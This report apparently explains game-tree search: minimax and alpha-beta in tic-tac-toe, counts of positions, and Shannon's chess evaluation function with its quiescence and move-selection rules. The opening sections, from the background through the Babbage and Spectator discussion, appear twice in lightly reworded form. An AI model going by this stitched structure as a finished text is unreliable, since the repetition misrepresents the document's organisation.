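# Exhaustive search and evaluation functions in game-playing programs: where judgement enters and who supplies it

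## Background: how a program plays tic-tac-toe perfectly

A program that plays a board game such as chess, checkers or tic-tac-toe usually picks its move by looking ahead through the legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, then comparing the positions it reaches. In a small game it can use exhaustive search, which follows every line that matters to the end of the game, where the rules determine who has won. In a large game it has to stop before the end, so it needs an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position from its current features without looking further ahead. Claude Shannon described one for chess in 1950, programmers wrote them by hand for decades afterwards, and many later programs learned theirs from games.

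Search calculates where moves lead, while an evaluation function expresses a preference between positions that someone or something must supply. In this report, a judgement is a preference between positions that neither the rules nor a completed calculation settles. Tic-tac-toe is a useful first example because a program can play it perfectly without judgement, which makes it easy to see what the designer must still supply.

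### The game tree and the minimax rule

Two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, with X going first. A player wins by filling a row, column or diagonal, and a full board without such a line is a draw. The game has perfect information, which *Adversarial Search*, a set of UMBC course notes, defines as both players seeing the complete state of the game. It involves no chance, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number can describe the result for both. A ply is one move by one player. The game tree of a position consists of all the positions reachable from it, joined by the legal moves between them. The starting position is the root, and the positions where the game ends are the leaves.

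Here is a position after six plies, with X to move. The numbers mark the empty squares.

```
 1 | 2 | O
---+---+---
 4 | O | X
---+---+---
 X | X | O
```

O holds two squares of a diagonal and threatens to complete it by taking square 1. X has three legal moves and O has two replies to each. At most one square is then left, so the tree has six leaves. A win for X scores +1, a draw scores 0 and a win for O scores −1.

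| X plays | O replies | X then plays | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Draw | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | X completes the left column | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | – | O completes the diagonal | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Draw | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | – | O completes the diagonal | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | X completes the left column | +1 |

The program then works backwards, assuming that O always chooses the lower score and X the highest. If X has taken square 1, O chooses between 0 and +1 and takes 0. If X has taken square 2, O chooses between −1 and 0 and takes −1. If X has taken square 4, O chooses between −1 and +1 and again takes −1. X therefore chooses from 0, −1 and −1, and plays on square 1. The position is a draw, and blocking on square 1 is the only move that secures it. Square 4 would win if O overlooked the diagonal, but the calculation gives no credit for this because it assumes O will choose the lower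 score.

This is the minimax rule, and the number it produces is the minimax value: the result when both sides play their best. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, define it recursively. In slightly simplified notation, with $u$ for a position and $v$ for any position one ply further on:

$$
\text{minimax}(u)=\begin{cases}\text{score}(u) & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_v \text{minimax}(v) & \text{if X is to move}\\ \min_v \text{minimax}(v) & \text{if O is to move}\end{cases}
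$$

The definition is recursive, but every move fills a square, so the recursion ends after at most nine moves. A short procedure called backward induction computes the values for the whole game, working from the ends of the tree back to the root.

1. List every position reachable from the empty board.
2. Give each finished position its score: +1, 0 or −1.
3. Find an unscored position whose successors all have scores. Give it the highest of them if X is to move, the lowest if O is.
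4. Repeat step 3 until the empty board has a score.
5. In play, choose any move that leads to a position with the same score as the present one.

In *Research & Re-Search*, a thesis on game-tree search, Plaat (1996) writes the same rule as a recursive routine. The routine follows one line of play at a time and passes the scores back up the tree as it returns, so it never has to hold the whole tree in memory.

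### How big the game is

In *Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees*, Lomont (2024) ran a program through the full game tree and counted 255,168 complete games. X wins 131,184 of them, O wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws.

One can check these figures without running a program. *Number of tic-tac-toe games won after n plays* (Bottomley, 2001) lists the wins ply by ply. The quickest wins take five plies, and there are 1,440 of them. X fills one of eight lines in any of six orders, while O puts two marks on the other six squares in one of 30 ways, and 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440. Removing the games that have ended at each ply and extending the rest into every free square gives 127,872 sequences that reach the ninth ply. X wins 81,792 of those, which leaves Lomont's 46,080 draws. The wins on odd plies add up to X's total, and those on even plies to O's.

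| Plies played | Move sequences | Games won at this ply | Distinct positions | Positions after symmetry | Finished positions after symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 0 | 72 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 504 | 0 | 252 | 38 | 0 |
| 4 | 3,024 | 0 | 756 | 108 | 0 |
| 5 | 15,120 | 1,440 | 1,260 | 174 | 21 |
| 6 | 54,720 | 5,328 | 1,520 | 204 | 21 |
| 7 | 148,176 | 47,952 | 1,140 | 153 | 58 |
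| 8 | 200,448 | 72,576 | 390 | 57 | 23 |
| 9 | 127,872 | 81,792 | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 549,946 | 209,088 | 5,478 | 765 | 138 |

Different orders of moves often lead to the same board. When Lomont's program recorded the boards it had already visited, the 549,946 nodes of the tree shrank to 5,478 distinct positions. Counting the possible boards ply by ply gives the same total. After six plies, for instance, there are 1,680 ways to place three X's and three O's, but in 160 of them X already has a line and the game would have stopped, so 1,520 remain.

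Rotating or reflecting the board doesn't affect play, so the only distinct opening moves are corner, edge and centre. Counting rotations and reflections as the same position leaves 765 positions, and the ply-by-ply figures that Cox gives in *Number of legal tic-tac-toe (or noughts and crosses) positions after n plays* add up to the same number.

Symmetry also reduces the number of finished boards. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame*, a data set for testing learning algorithms, contains all 958 of them. OEIS's *Number of distinct terminal tic-tac-toe positions after n plays*, from a public catalogue of number sequences, gives a total of 138 when rotations and reflections count as the same board. UMBC divides the 138 into 91 wins for X, 44 for O and 3 draws, and the counts by ply confirm this split. O can complete a line only on an even ply, which gives 21 wins on ply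 six and 23 on ply eight, for a total of 44. X has 21 wins on ply five and 58 on ply seven. Ibeas (2018), in *Number of distinct (up to rotation and reflection) tic-tac-toe positions*, counts another 12 wins for X among the 15 full boards, which brings X's total to 91 and leaves three draws.

None of these tallies gives the value of the game. X wins 51 per cent of all possible games and only 18 per cent are drawn, yet perfect play leads to a draw. Ibeas also counts the positions from which X can force a win, and the empty board is not one of them, so X cannot force a win from the start. Neither can O, who after X's opening is in the same position as a starting player except that an enemy mark is already on the board, and an extra enemy mark never helps. In *How to Win at Tic-Tac-Toe*, Do assumes that nearly every reader already knows the game is a draw. O must still play carefully to get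 one. X can force a win from seven of the twelve different positions after two plies, and every reply to a corner opening except the centre loses.

### Getting the same answer with less work

A program can find the exact value without visiting every leaf. In the six-leaf example, if it examines square 1 first, it finds that X can get a draw there. It then tries square 2 and finds that O can win by replying on square 1. Square 2 is therefore worth −1 to X whatever the other reply leads to, and because X can already get a draw, the program can drop the move without examining that reply. It can reject square 4 in the same way, so it examines four leaves instead of six. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. As it searches each line of play, it keeps track of alpha, the score X can already be sure of, and beta, the score to which O can already hold X. It abandons a position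 as soon as these bounds show that searching further there cannot affect the choice at the root. The value at the root stays the same because one of the players has an option earlier in the line that is at least as good for them, and so has no reason to enter the abandoned branch.

How much this saves depends on the order of the moves. If the program tries X's losing moves and O's weaker replies first, it visits all six leaves. In a tree with $w$ moves at every position and a depth of $d$ plies, the best case is $w^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+w^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$ leaves instead of $w^d$, according to Plaat's thesis. With ten moves and six plies, that is 1,999 leaves instead of a million. Strong programs come close to this best case. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), they try the best move first in more than 90 per cent of positions.

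Several people seem to have discovered alpha-beta independently in the late 1950s. Arthur Samuel, who was then writing a checkers program, later said he had left it out of his account because other parts of the program seemed more significant. *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified* (Nipkow, 2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that a search started with the widest possible bounds returns exactly the minimax value.

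### What the designer still has to supply

Nobody tells the program that the centre is strong or that corners are better than edges. The designer does have to write the rules as code that generates the legal moves and recognises a finished game, and choose the three scores. The minimax rule only compares scores, so any three numbers in the same order produce the same play. Nipkow's proof uses no numbers, only an order from worst to best. That order represents what the players are trying to achieve, but it doesn't account for speed. A win now and a win two plies later both score +1, so a designer who wants the program to finish quickly has to add that separately.

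Taking the minimum in the rule means assuming that O never makes a mistake. UMBC gives the usual defence of this assumption, which is that you can only do better against a weaker opponent. This is true of the guaranteed result, but minimax gives the same value to any two moves with the same guarantee, even though one may give a fallible opponent many more chances to go wrong.

Ties between moves are common. On the empty board all nine moves score 0, and the program still has to play one of them. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, met this problem when he sketched an automaton to play the game. He described it in his memoirs, in the chapter that Standard Ebooks prints as *The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge*. When two moves were equally good, he wrote, "no reason existed within the machine to direct his choice", and unless he added some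 way to choose, the machine would attempt two contradictory motions at once. His solution was to have the machine keep a count of games won. If the count was even, the automaton made one move, and if it was odd, the other. With three equal moves, it divided the count by three and used the remainder to choose.

The Spectator's *The Metaphysics of an Automaton*, a July 1864 essay on Babbage's book, called the rule arbitrary and pointed out that Babbage, not the machine, had chosen it. The essay also located judgement in this free choice between equally good moves, which seems to me the wrong place for it.

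## Background: how a program plays tic-tac-toe perfectly

A program that plays a board game such as chess, checkers or tic-tac-toe usually picks its move by looking ahead. It works out the legal moves, the opponent's possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, then compares the positions it reaches. In a small game it can do an exhaustive search, which follows every line that matters to the end, where the rules determine who has won. In a large game it has to stop before the end and use an evaluation function, a rule that scores a position from its present features without looking further ahead. Claude Shannon described one for chess in 1950, programmers wrote them by hand for decades afterwards, and many later programs learned theirs from games.

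Search is a calculation, but an evaluation function expresses a preference between positions, and that preference needs a source. In this report, a judgement is a preference between positions that neither the rules nor a completed calculation settles. A program can play tic-tac-toe perfectly without any judgement, so the game makes it easy to see what the designer still has to supply.

### The game tree and the minimax rule

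Two players take turns marking the squares of a three-by-three grid, X first. A player wins by marking all three squares of a row, column or diagonal, and the game is a draw if the board fills without such a line. The game has perfect information, which *Adversarial Search*, a set of UMBC course notes, defines as both players having access to the complete state of the game. It involves no chance, and one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single number can describe the result for both. A ply is one move by one player. The game tree of a position consists of all the positions reachable from it, joined by legal moves. The starting position is the root, and the positions where the game is over are the leaves.

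Here is a position after six plies, with X to move. The numbers mark the empty squares.

```
 1 | 2 | O
---+---+---
 4 | O | X
---+---+---
 X | X | O
```

O holds two squares of a diagonal and threatens to complete it on square 1. X has three legal moves, O has two replies to each, and at most one move can follow, so the tree has six leaves. A win for X scores +1, a draw 0 and a win for O −1.

| X plays | O replies | X then plays | Result | Score |
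|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | Draw | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | X completes the left column | +1 |
| 2 | 1 | – | O completes the diagonal | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | Draw | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | – | O completes the diagonal | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | X completes the left column | +1 |

The program then works backwards. If X has taken square 1, O chooses between 0 and +1 and takes 0, because O wants the lower score. If X has taken square 2, O chooses between −1 and 0 and takes −1. If X has taken square 4, O chooses between −1 and +1 and again takes −1. X wants the highest of 0, −1 and −1, so it blocks on square 1. The position is therefore a draw, and the block is the only move that secures it. Playing on square 4 would win if O overlooked the diagonal, but the calculation ignores that possibility because it assumes O always takes the lowest score.

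This is the minimax rule, and the number it produces is the minimax value: the result when both sides play their best. Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2025), in *Formal Verification of Minimax Algorithms*, define it recursively. In slightly simplified notation, with $u$ for a position and $v$ for any position one ply further on:

$$
\text{minimax}(u)=\begin{cases}\text{score}(u) & \text{if the game is over}\\ \max_v \text{minimax}(v) & \text{if X is to move}\\ \min_v \text{minimax}(v) & \text{if O is to move}\end{cases}
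$$

The definition is recursive, but the recursion always ends because every move fills a square, so no line of play is longer than nine plies. Backward induction is a short procedure that works out the values for the whole game, from the ends of the tree towards the root.

1. List every position reachable from the empty board.
2. Give each finished position its score: +1, 0 or −1.
3. Find an unscored position whose successors all have scores. Give it the highest of them if X is to move, the lowest if O is.
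4. Repeat step 3 until the empty board has a score.
5. In play, choose any move that leads to a position with the same score as the present one.

Plaat's thesis on game-tree search, *Research & Re-Search* (1996), gives the same rule as a recursive routine that searches one line of play at a time and passes the scores back up as it returns, so it never has to hold the whole tree in memory.

### How big the game is

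*Minimal Size Tic Tac Toe Trees* (Lomont, 2024) uses a program to traverse the full game tree and counts 255,168 complete games. X wins 131,184 of them, O wins 77,904, and 46,080 are draws.

Readers can check these figures without running a program. Bottomley (2001), in *Number of tic-tac-toe games won after n plays*, lists the number of wins at each ply. The quickest wins take five plies. X can fill any of eight lines in six orders, and O can place two marks on the other six squares in 30 ways, which gives 8 × 6 × 30 = 1,440 games. If the games that have ended are removed at each ply and the rest branch into the free squares, 127,872 sequences reach the ninth ply. X wins 81,792 of those, and the remaining 46,080 are draws, which matches Lomont's figure. The wins on odd plies add up to X's total, and those on even plies add up to O's.

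| Plies played | Move sequences | Games won at this ply | Distinct positions | Positions after symmetry | Finished positions after symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 72 | 0 | 72 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 504 | 0 | 252 | 38 | 0 |
| 4 | 3,024 | 0 | 756 | 108 | 0 |
| 5 | 15,120 | 1,440 | 1,260 | 174 | 21 |
| 6 | 54,720 | 5,328 | 1,520 | 204 | 21 |
| 7 | 148,176 | 47,952 | 1,140 | 153 | 58 |
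| 8 | 200,448 | 72,576 | 390 | 57 | 23 |
| 9 | 127,872 | 81,792 | 78 | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 549,946 | 209,088 | 5,478 | 765 | 138 |

Different orders of moves often lead to the same board. Lomont's program recorded the boards it had already visited, which reduced the tree's 549,946 nodes to 5,478 distinct positions. Counting the legal positions after each ply gives the same total. After six plies, for instance, there are 1,680 ways to place three X's and three O's, but in 160 of them X already has a line and the game would have stopped, so 1,520 remain.

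Rotating or reflecting the board does not affect play, so there are only three distinct opening moves: corner, edge and centre. Counting rotations and reflections as the same position leaves 765 positions, which matches the sum of the ply-by-ply figures in Cox's *Number of legal tic-tac-toe (or noughts and crosses) positions after n plays*.

Symmetry also reduces the number of finished boards, from 958 to 138. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Tic-Tac-Toe Endgame*, a data set for testing learning algorithms, contains all 958. *Number of distinct terminal tic-tac-toe positions after n plays*, in OEIS, a public catalogue of number sequences, counts the 138 by ply. UMBC divides the 138 into 91 wins for X, 44 for O and 3 draws, which agrees with the counts by ply. O can complete a line only on an even ply, and those plies give 21 + 23 = 44 wins. X has 21 + 58 wins from plies five and seven,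 and Ibeas (2018), in *Number of distinct (up to rotation and reflection) tic-tac-toe positions*, counts 12 more among the 15 full boards. That makes 91 wins for X and leaves three draws.

None of these tallies gives the value of the game. X wins 51 per cent of all possible games and only 18 per cent are draws, yet perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Ibeas also counts the positions from which X can force a win, and they do not include the empty board, where the game starts. O cannot force a win either, because after X's opening O is in the position of a starting player who faces an extra enemy mark, which never helps. Do's *How to Win at Tic-Tac-Toe* assumes that nearly every reader already knows the result. O still needs some care to hold the draw, since X can force a win from seven of the twelve different positions after two plies, and every reply to a corner opening except the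 centre loses.

### Getting the same answer with less work

A program can find the exact value of a position without visiting every leaf. In the six-leaf example, suppose it examines square 1 first and finds that X can get a draw there. It then examines square 2 and finds that O wins by replying on square 1. Square 2 is therefore worth −1 to X, which is worse than the draw, so the program can reject it without examining O's other reply. It rejects square 4 in the same way, having looked at four leaves instead of six. Alpha-beta pruning applies this reasoning throughout the tree. The search keeps two numbers as it follows each line of play. Alpha is the score X can already be sure of, and beta is the score to which O can already hold X. The search abandons a position as soon as these bounds show that one player has an option at least as good earlier on, because that player has no reason to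 let the game reach the position, and nothing below it can change the value at the root.

How much this saves depends on the order in which the program tries the moves. If it tries X's losing moves first and O's weaker replies first, it visits all six leaves. For a tree with $w$ moves at every position and a depth of $d$ plies, Plaat's thesis gives the best case as $w^{\lceil d/2\rceil}+w^{\lfloor d/2\rfloor}-1$ leaves instead of $w^d$. With ten moves and six plies, that is 1,999 leaves instead of a million. Strong programs come close to this best case. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), the first move they try is the best one in more than 90 per cent of positions.

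Several people seem to have discovered alpha-beta independently in the late 1950s. Arthur Samuel, who was writing a checkers program at the time, later said he had left it out of his account of the program because other parts seemed more significant to him. Nipkow (2024), in *Alpha-Beta Pruning Verified*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that alpha-beta returns exactly the minimax value when the search starts with the widest possible bounds.

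### What the designer still has to supply

Nobody tells the program that the centre is strong or that corners are better than edges. The designer writes the rules, as code that generates the legal moves and recognises a finished game, and chooses the three scores. Any three numbers in the same order produce the same play, because minimax only compares scores. Nipkow's proof uses no numbers, only an order from worst to best. That order represents what the players are trying to achieve, but it doesn't account for speed. A win now and a win two plies later both count +1, so a designer who wants the program to finish quickly has to add that separately.

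The minimum in the rule represents an O who never makes a mistake. UMBC gives the usual defence of this assumption, that you can only do better against a weaker opponent. That is right about the guaranteed result. But minimax gives two moves the same value if they guarantee the same result, even when a fallible opponent is much more likely to go wrong after one of them.

This matters because ties are common. On the empty board all nine moves score 0, and the program still has to play one of them. Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, ran into this problem when he sketched an automaton to play the game. He wrote in his memoirs (in the chapter titled *The Author's Further Contributions to Human Knowledge* in the Standard Ebooks edition) that when two moves were equally good, "no reason existed within the machine to direct his choice", and that without a further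 provision the mechanism would attempt two contradictory motions. His solution was to keep a count of games won. If the count was even, the automaton made one move, and if it was odd, the other. With three equal moves, it divided the count by three and used the remainder to choose.

The Spectator's *The Metaphysics of an Automaton*, a July 1864 essay on Babbage's book, called the odd-or-even rule arbitrary and pointed out that Babbage, not the machine, had selected it. The essay located judgement in the free choice between equally good moves. But if judgement means preferring one position to another, this choice involves none, because the rule picks a move without ranking it above the alternative.

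The choice of move can still affect how often the program wins. Lomont worked out the smallest lookup table that never loses, which has 96 entries, and tested it in runs of 100,000 games against an opponent who moved at random. Moving second, the table won 85.1 per cent of its games, while a player using the full tree won 77.6 per cent. Moving first, the table did slightly worse, with 95.8 per cent against 96.8. Neither player lost a game. Lomont had selected the table's moves to save entries, not to beat weak players, so its higher win rate when moving second was accidental. A designer who wanted such gains would need a theory of how people blunder, which minimax does not provide.

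Even that would be an opinion about opponents. The rules, the three scores, the assumption that the opponent plays perfectly and a rule for ties involve no opinion about who is ahead in an unfinished position, because the search can always continue to the end of the game.

### Scoring a position before the end

When a game is too big to search to the end, the minimax routine stays the same, as Plaat points out in his thesis. A leaf becomes any position where the search stops, and the program calls an evaluation function there instead of checking for a win, loss or draw.

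UMBC gives an example of an evaluation function for tic-tac-toe, though the game doesn't need one: the number of lines that contain no O minus the number that contain no X. In the six-leaf position, one line contains no O (the left column) and two contain no X (the top row and the diagonal). The score is −1, which means that O is a little ahead, although the exact value is a draw. After X's move, the score is +1 for square 1, 0 for square 2 and −1 for square 4. A program that looked one ply ahead and used this formula would therefore find the right move, but it would also rank square 2 above square 4, even though both lose.

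On the empty board, the formula gives 4 to an opening in the centre, 3 to a corner and 2 to an edge. All three openings are draws with perfect play. The centre scores highest because whoever wrote the formula chose to count open lines, and in tic-tac-toe anyone can check that preference against the exact values. For chess, UMBC puts the search tree at about $35^{100}$ nodes, and exact values are not available for most positions.

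## Where judgement enters when the search stops early

On an empty board, the open-lines formula can't make a program choose a losing move, because every first move leads to a draw with perfect play, but three plies later it can.

### A losing move in tic-tac-toe

X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and O is to move.

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

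From O's side, the score is O's open lines minus X's. O has three open lines: the middle row, the middle column and the diagonal from 3 to 7. X's open lines are the four sides of the board. A move to a corner blocks two of those sides and scores 3 − 2 = +1, while a move to an edge blocks one and scores 3 − 3 = 0. A program that looks one ply ahead therefore takes a corner.

Taking the corner loses by force. If O takes square 3, it threatens to complete the diagonal, so X has to block on 7. X is then one square short of completing both the left column and the bottom row, and O can block only one of them. Taking an edge is safe. If O takes square 2, X has to block the middle column on 8, O blocks the bottom row on 7, and the game ends in a draw.

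Searching deeper corrects the mistake, but not steadily. The table gives O's score for each move when the program searches a fixed number of plies, recognises finished games and applies the formula to unfinished leaves.

| Plies searched | Corner | Edge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 0 | Corner |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | Corner |
| 3 | +1 | +1 | Tie |
| 4 | Loss | 0 | Edge |

In the three-ply search, the moves behind the corner's score of +1 lead to a position that X wins on the next move. The formula doesn't reflect this because it counts a line with two X's the same as a line with one and doesn't include whose turn it is. The fourth ply reaches the end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

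Changing the weights does not help. If O's open lines have any positive weight $a$ and X's any positive weight $b$, the corner scores $3a-2b$ and the edge $3a-3b$, so the corner is always ahead by $b$. *Exercise 5.9* in AIMA, a standard AI textbook, uses a richer formula that gives three points for a line with two of a player's marks and none of the opponent's, and one point for a line with a single mark. This formula also ranks the losing move higher, scoring the corner 3 and the edge 2.

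The designer could add a feature for forks, which are moves that create two threats at once. Counting the squares where X could fork would not separate the two moves, because each leaves X only one such square, 7. But the corner's threat forces X to play on 7, while the edge's threat forces X to play elsewhere. A feature that recorded where X must play would give the right answer at one ply, but it would amount to a short search that the designer had done in advance and written into the formula.

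### Shannon's evaluation function

Chess programs have to stop searching before the game ends. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, took 30 legal moves as typical of a position, based on the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's averages from master games. One move by each side then gives about $10^3$ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves a side gives $10^{120}$ lines of play. Shannon wrote that a machine examining one line every microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move, though the division gives about $10^{106}$. Hsu (2025), in *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950*, estimates that 100,000 modern processors working together are about $10^8$ times faster, which still leaves the calculation out of reach.

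Shannon also considered a dictionary that listed the right move for every position. He put the number of positions at roughly $10^{43}$. His formula, as Hsu points out, counts only boards with all 32 pieces and includes some impossible arrangements. In *John's Chess Playground*, Tromp gives a modern estimate of $4.8\times10^{44}$ legal positions, based on sampling two million positions at random and working out, with other programmers, whether each could arise in a game. A dictionary of either size would be impractical.

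Some games have a formula that replaces the search. Shannon's example was Nim, in which players take matches from piles. A player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move is in a losing position, and otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 become 011, 100 and 101. The middle column has a single one, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the first pile. The formula is an evaluation function, since it uses only the current position, but it involves no judgement because it gives the exact result.

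Shannon doubted that anyone would find such a formula for chess, and offered an approximate one. In a shorter notation than his, it is:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(P)={}&200\,\Delta K+9\,\Delta Q+5\,\Delta R+3\,(\Delta B+\Delta N)+\Delta P\\
&-0.5\,(\Delta D+\Delta S+\Delta I)+0.1\,\Delta M+\dots
\end{aligned}
$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's value minus Black's. The letters on the first line give the number of kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. $D$, $S$ and $I$ give the number of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend. $M$ is mobility, measured for example as the number of legal moves. A positive total favours White.

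The coefficients have different origins. The values 9, 5, 3, 3 and 1 are the chess player's traditional piece values, which Shannon called generalisations from the evidence of many games. The king's 200 only has to exceed everything else combined, so that the program treats losing the king as losing the game. Shannon wrote that the 0.5 and the 0.1 "are merely the writer's rough estimate". The dots at the end stand for other terms he thought the formula should include.

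A missing term can matter as early as the first move. The starting position scores 0 because the two sides are identical. If White advances the king's pawn two squares, White has 30 moves available, counted as if it were White's turn again, while Black has 20. The mobility term gives White +1.0 for this, as much as an extra pawn. Advancing the same pawn one square also gives White 30 moves, so a one-ply search with this formula scores the two openings equally. Only the two-square advance puts a pawn in the centre, a feature that Shannon's appendix lists as a possible addition to the formula. The appendix also lists advanced knights, rooks on open files, attacks on squares near the king, and pins. It leaves out forks and discovered checks because Shannon expected the search to deal with them, though he admitted that there was no sharp line between the two groups.

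Shannon outlined the program as ten routines. Eight of them make moves, list the legal moves for each type of piece and check that they are legal. Another computes $f(P)$, and a master routine does the maximising and minimising. With only the first eight, a machine can play legal chess by picking moves at random. Shannon played a few games against this random play and usually checkmated it in four or five moves.

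### How one weight changes the move

Suppose a search has reduced White's choice to two lines. Line A ends with White a pawn ahead but with eight fewer legal moves than Black. Line B ends with material equal and White with four more legal moves than Black. The evaluation function's other terms are the same for both lines.

| Line | Material | Mobility | Score with mobility at 0.1 | Score with mobility at 0.05 |
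|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | +4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The program plays line B with Shannon's mobility weight of 0.1 and line A with a weight of 0.05. For a weight $w$, the lines score equally when $1-8w=4w$, so the choice flips at $w=1/12$, or about 0.083. The program searches the same tree in both cases, so its preference for B comes from a number that Shannon guessed. Only a search to the end of the game could show whether that preference is right.

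The weights also determine which replies the program expects from its opponent. The exhaustive search of tic-tac-toe assumed that O would make the best possible replies, whereas a depth-limited search assumes that the opponent will head for the positions that the program's own formula scores lowest. In UMBC's *Adversarial Search and Games*, an opponent who "plays well" is one who applies the same criterion as the program. A real opponent who values mobility differently may play something else.

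Small coefficients can combine to produce odd results. Two white pawns that are each doubled and isolated add 2 for material. If the program counts both as doubled and both as isolated, it subtracts 0.5 four times, which leaves them with a net value of zero. Apart from any effect on mobility, the program will then give up both pawns for nothing in return, which few players would do.

The form of the function is also a choice. UMBC attributes to Alan Turing a chess function that divides White's total piece value by Black's instead of subtracting Black's from White's. If White leads by 30 points to 29 and the players exchange queens, the totals become 21 and 20. Shannon's material terms still give +1, but Turing's ratio rises from about 1.03 to 1.05. The ratio therefore rewards the side that is ahead for exchanging pieces, as chess players are commonly advised to do.

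No single value for a piece is right in every position. Hsu gives a position where White threatens mate with a rook. A black knight on d6 can jump to f5 and meet the threat, but a bishop on d6 cannot, though Shannon's formula values both at 3. Hsu also shows that the same arrangement of pieces can have different values depending on whether Black still has the right to castle. Shannon knew the limits of such rules. When he gave the piece values, he put an exclamation mark after "other things being equal", and he said that counterexamples probably exist for any chess principle.

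Shannon saw that a designer could use the coefficients to give the program a style. The designer could make it a positional player by giving high values to positional weaknesses, or a combination player by having it search forcing lines more intensively. The designer could also set its strength by changing the search depth or adding and removing terms. In an extract reprinted in Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950), Shannon remarked that a designer annoyed at losing to the machine could easily weaken it.

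### What the score measures

An exact evaluation of chess would have only three values, for a win, a draw and a loss. Shannon's function has a more or less continuous range, which he thought was right because a player who is a queen ahead usually wins easily, while a player who is a pawn ahead may find it very difficult to win. This difference wouldn't matter between perfect players, for whom the smallest winning advantage is as good as mate in one. Shannon imagined two such players studying the board briefly and then, without making a move, either agreeing to a draw or one of them resigning.

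A fallible player is therefore more likely to win as White from a position scored +9 than from one scored +1, even though both may be exact wins. This likelihood is a different quantity from the minimax value. In tic-tac-toe, minimax did not take into account how hard a move was to answer. Shannon's function partly does so at the leaves by giving a higher score to a large lead, which can survive later mistakes, but the program still combines the scores as if both sides would choose perfectly.

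The continuous scale also changes what counts as a tie. In tic-tac-toe, two moves either had the same value or did not. Shannon suggested that the machine choose at random among moves of nearly equal value, so that an opponent could not win the same game repeatedly. Someone therefore has to decide how small a difference in value counts as nearly equal.

### Choosing where to stop

A depth-limited minimax search behaves as if the game stopped at its leaves, as *Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (2025) puts it. The resulting score can be badly wrong if a leaf falls in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after White's queen captures Black's queen, it records a winning nine-point lead for White, even though Black can recapture on the next ply. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* (2024), a paper on training data for the networks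 that many chess programs now use to score positions, describes a search that wins a pawn on its last ply but misses the loss of a rook one ply later.

Shannon called a search of every line to the same depth a type A strategy, and considered it both slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side takes about $10^9$ evaluations, or more than 16 minutes at one per microsecond. The play is still weak because the search stops at that depth even if a player is in check. A type B strategy would examine only selected moves, and would follow forcing lines until the position settled.

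Shannon proposed a test, $g(P)$, to decide whether a position had settled. It equals 1 if a less valuable piece attacks a more valuable one, if more pieces attack a piece than defend it, or if a check is available on a square that the opponent controls. Otherwise it equals 0. The program would continue each line until $g(P)=0$, but always for at least two moves and never for more than about ten. Shannon called this definition crude.

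Later programs usually search to a fixed depth and then run a quiescence search, which continues from each leaf until the position is quiet. According to Plaat's thesis, "quiet" usually means that no captures are available and the player to move is not in check. *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset* instead defines it as having no winning tactical moves, which is closer to what a designer wants but harder to apply, because checking for such moves requires a search.

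Most programs therefore use a shortcut. Hsu describes static exchange evaluation, which adds up the captures on one square without playing them out on the board. Suppose White's rook and queen both attack a knight that a pawn defends. White's rook takes the knight (+3), the pawn takes the rook (−5), and the queen takes the pawn (+1). The total is −1, so the quiescence search does not begin the exchange. Hsu calls the method imprecise by design and gives a position from Chinese chess where it fails because the exchange opens a line of attack that the calculation leaves out. Accounting for such changes would take more time and, Hsu observes, would become equivalent to searching a step deeper.

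These tests depend on the piece values, so those values affect where the search stops as well as how it scores the leaves. Under Shannon's values, a knight that attacks a defended bishop does not make the position unsettled, because both pieces are worth 3. If the designer raises the bishop's value to 3.25, $g(P)$ becomes 1 and the search continues.

Stopping rules markedly affected playing strength. Plaat's thesis attributes the success of Richard Greenblatt's program, the best of the late 1960s, partly to carefully chosen quiescence rules. It also notes that Chess 4.0, which won in 1973 with a fixed-depth search of every move, kept a quiescence search at the leaves. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) still treats stopping in mid-capture as probably the biggest problem a simple alpha-beta program must solve.

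### Choosing which moves to explore

A Type B program also needs a way to choose which moves to explore. Shannon's function $h(P,M)$ would score each move $M$ in a position $P$, and the program would explore only moves that scored above a threshold. Checks, captures, attacking moves and developing moves would get high scores, defensive moves medium scores, and other moves low scores. The threshold would rise with depth, so the program would consider all its own first moves, only the more forceful replies, and even fewer moves after that.

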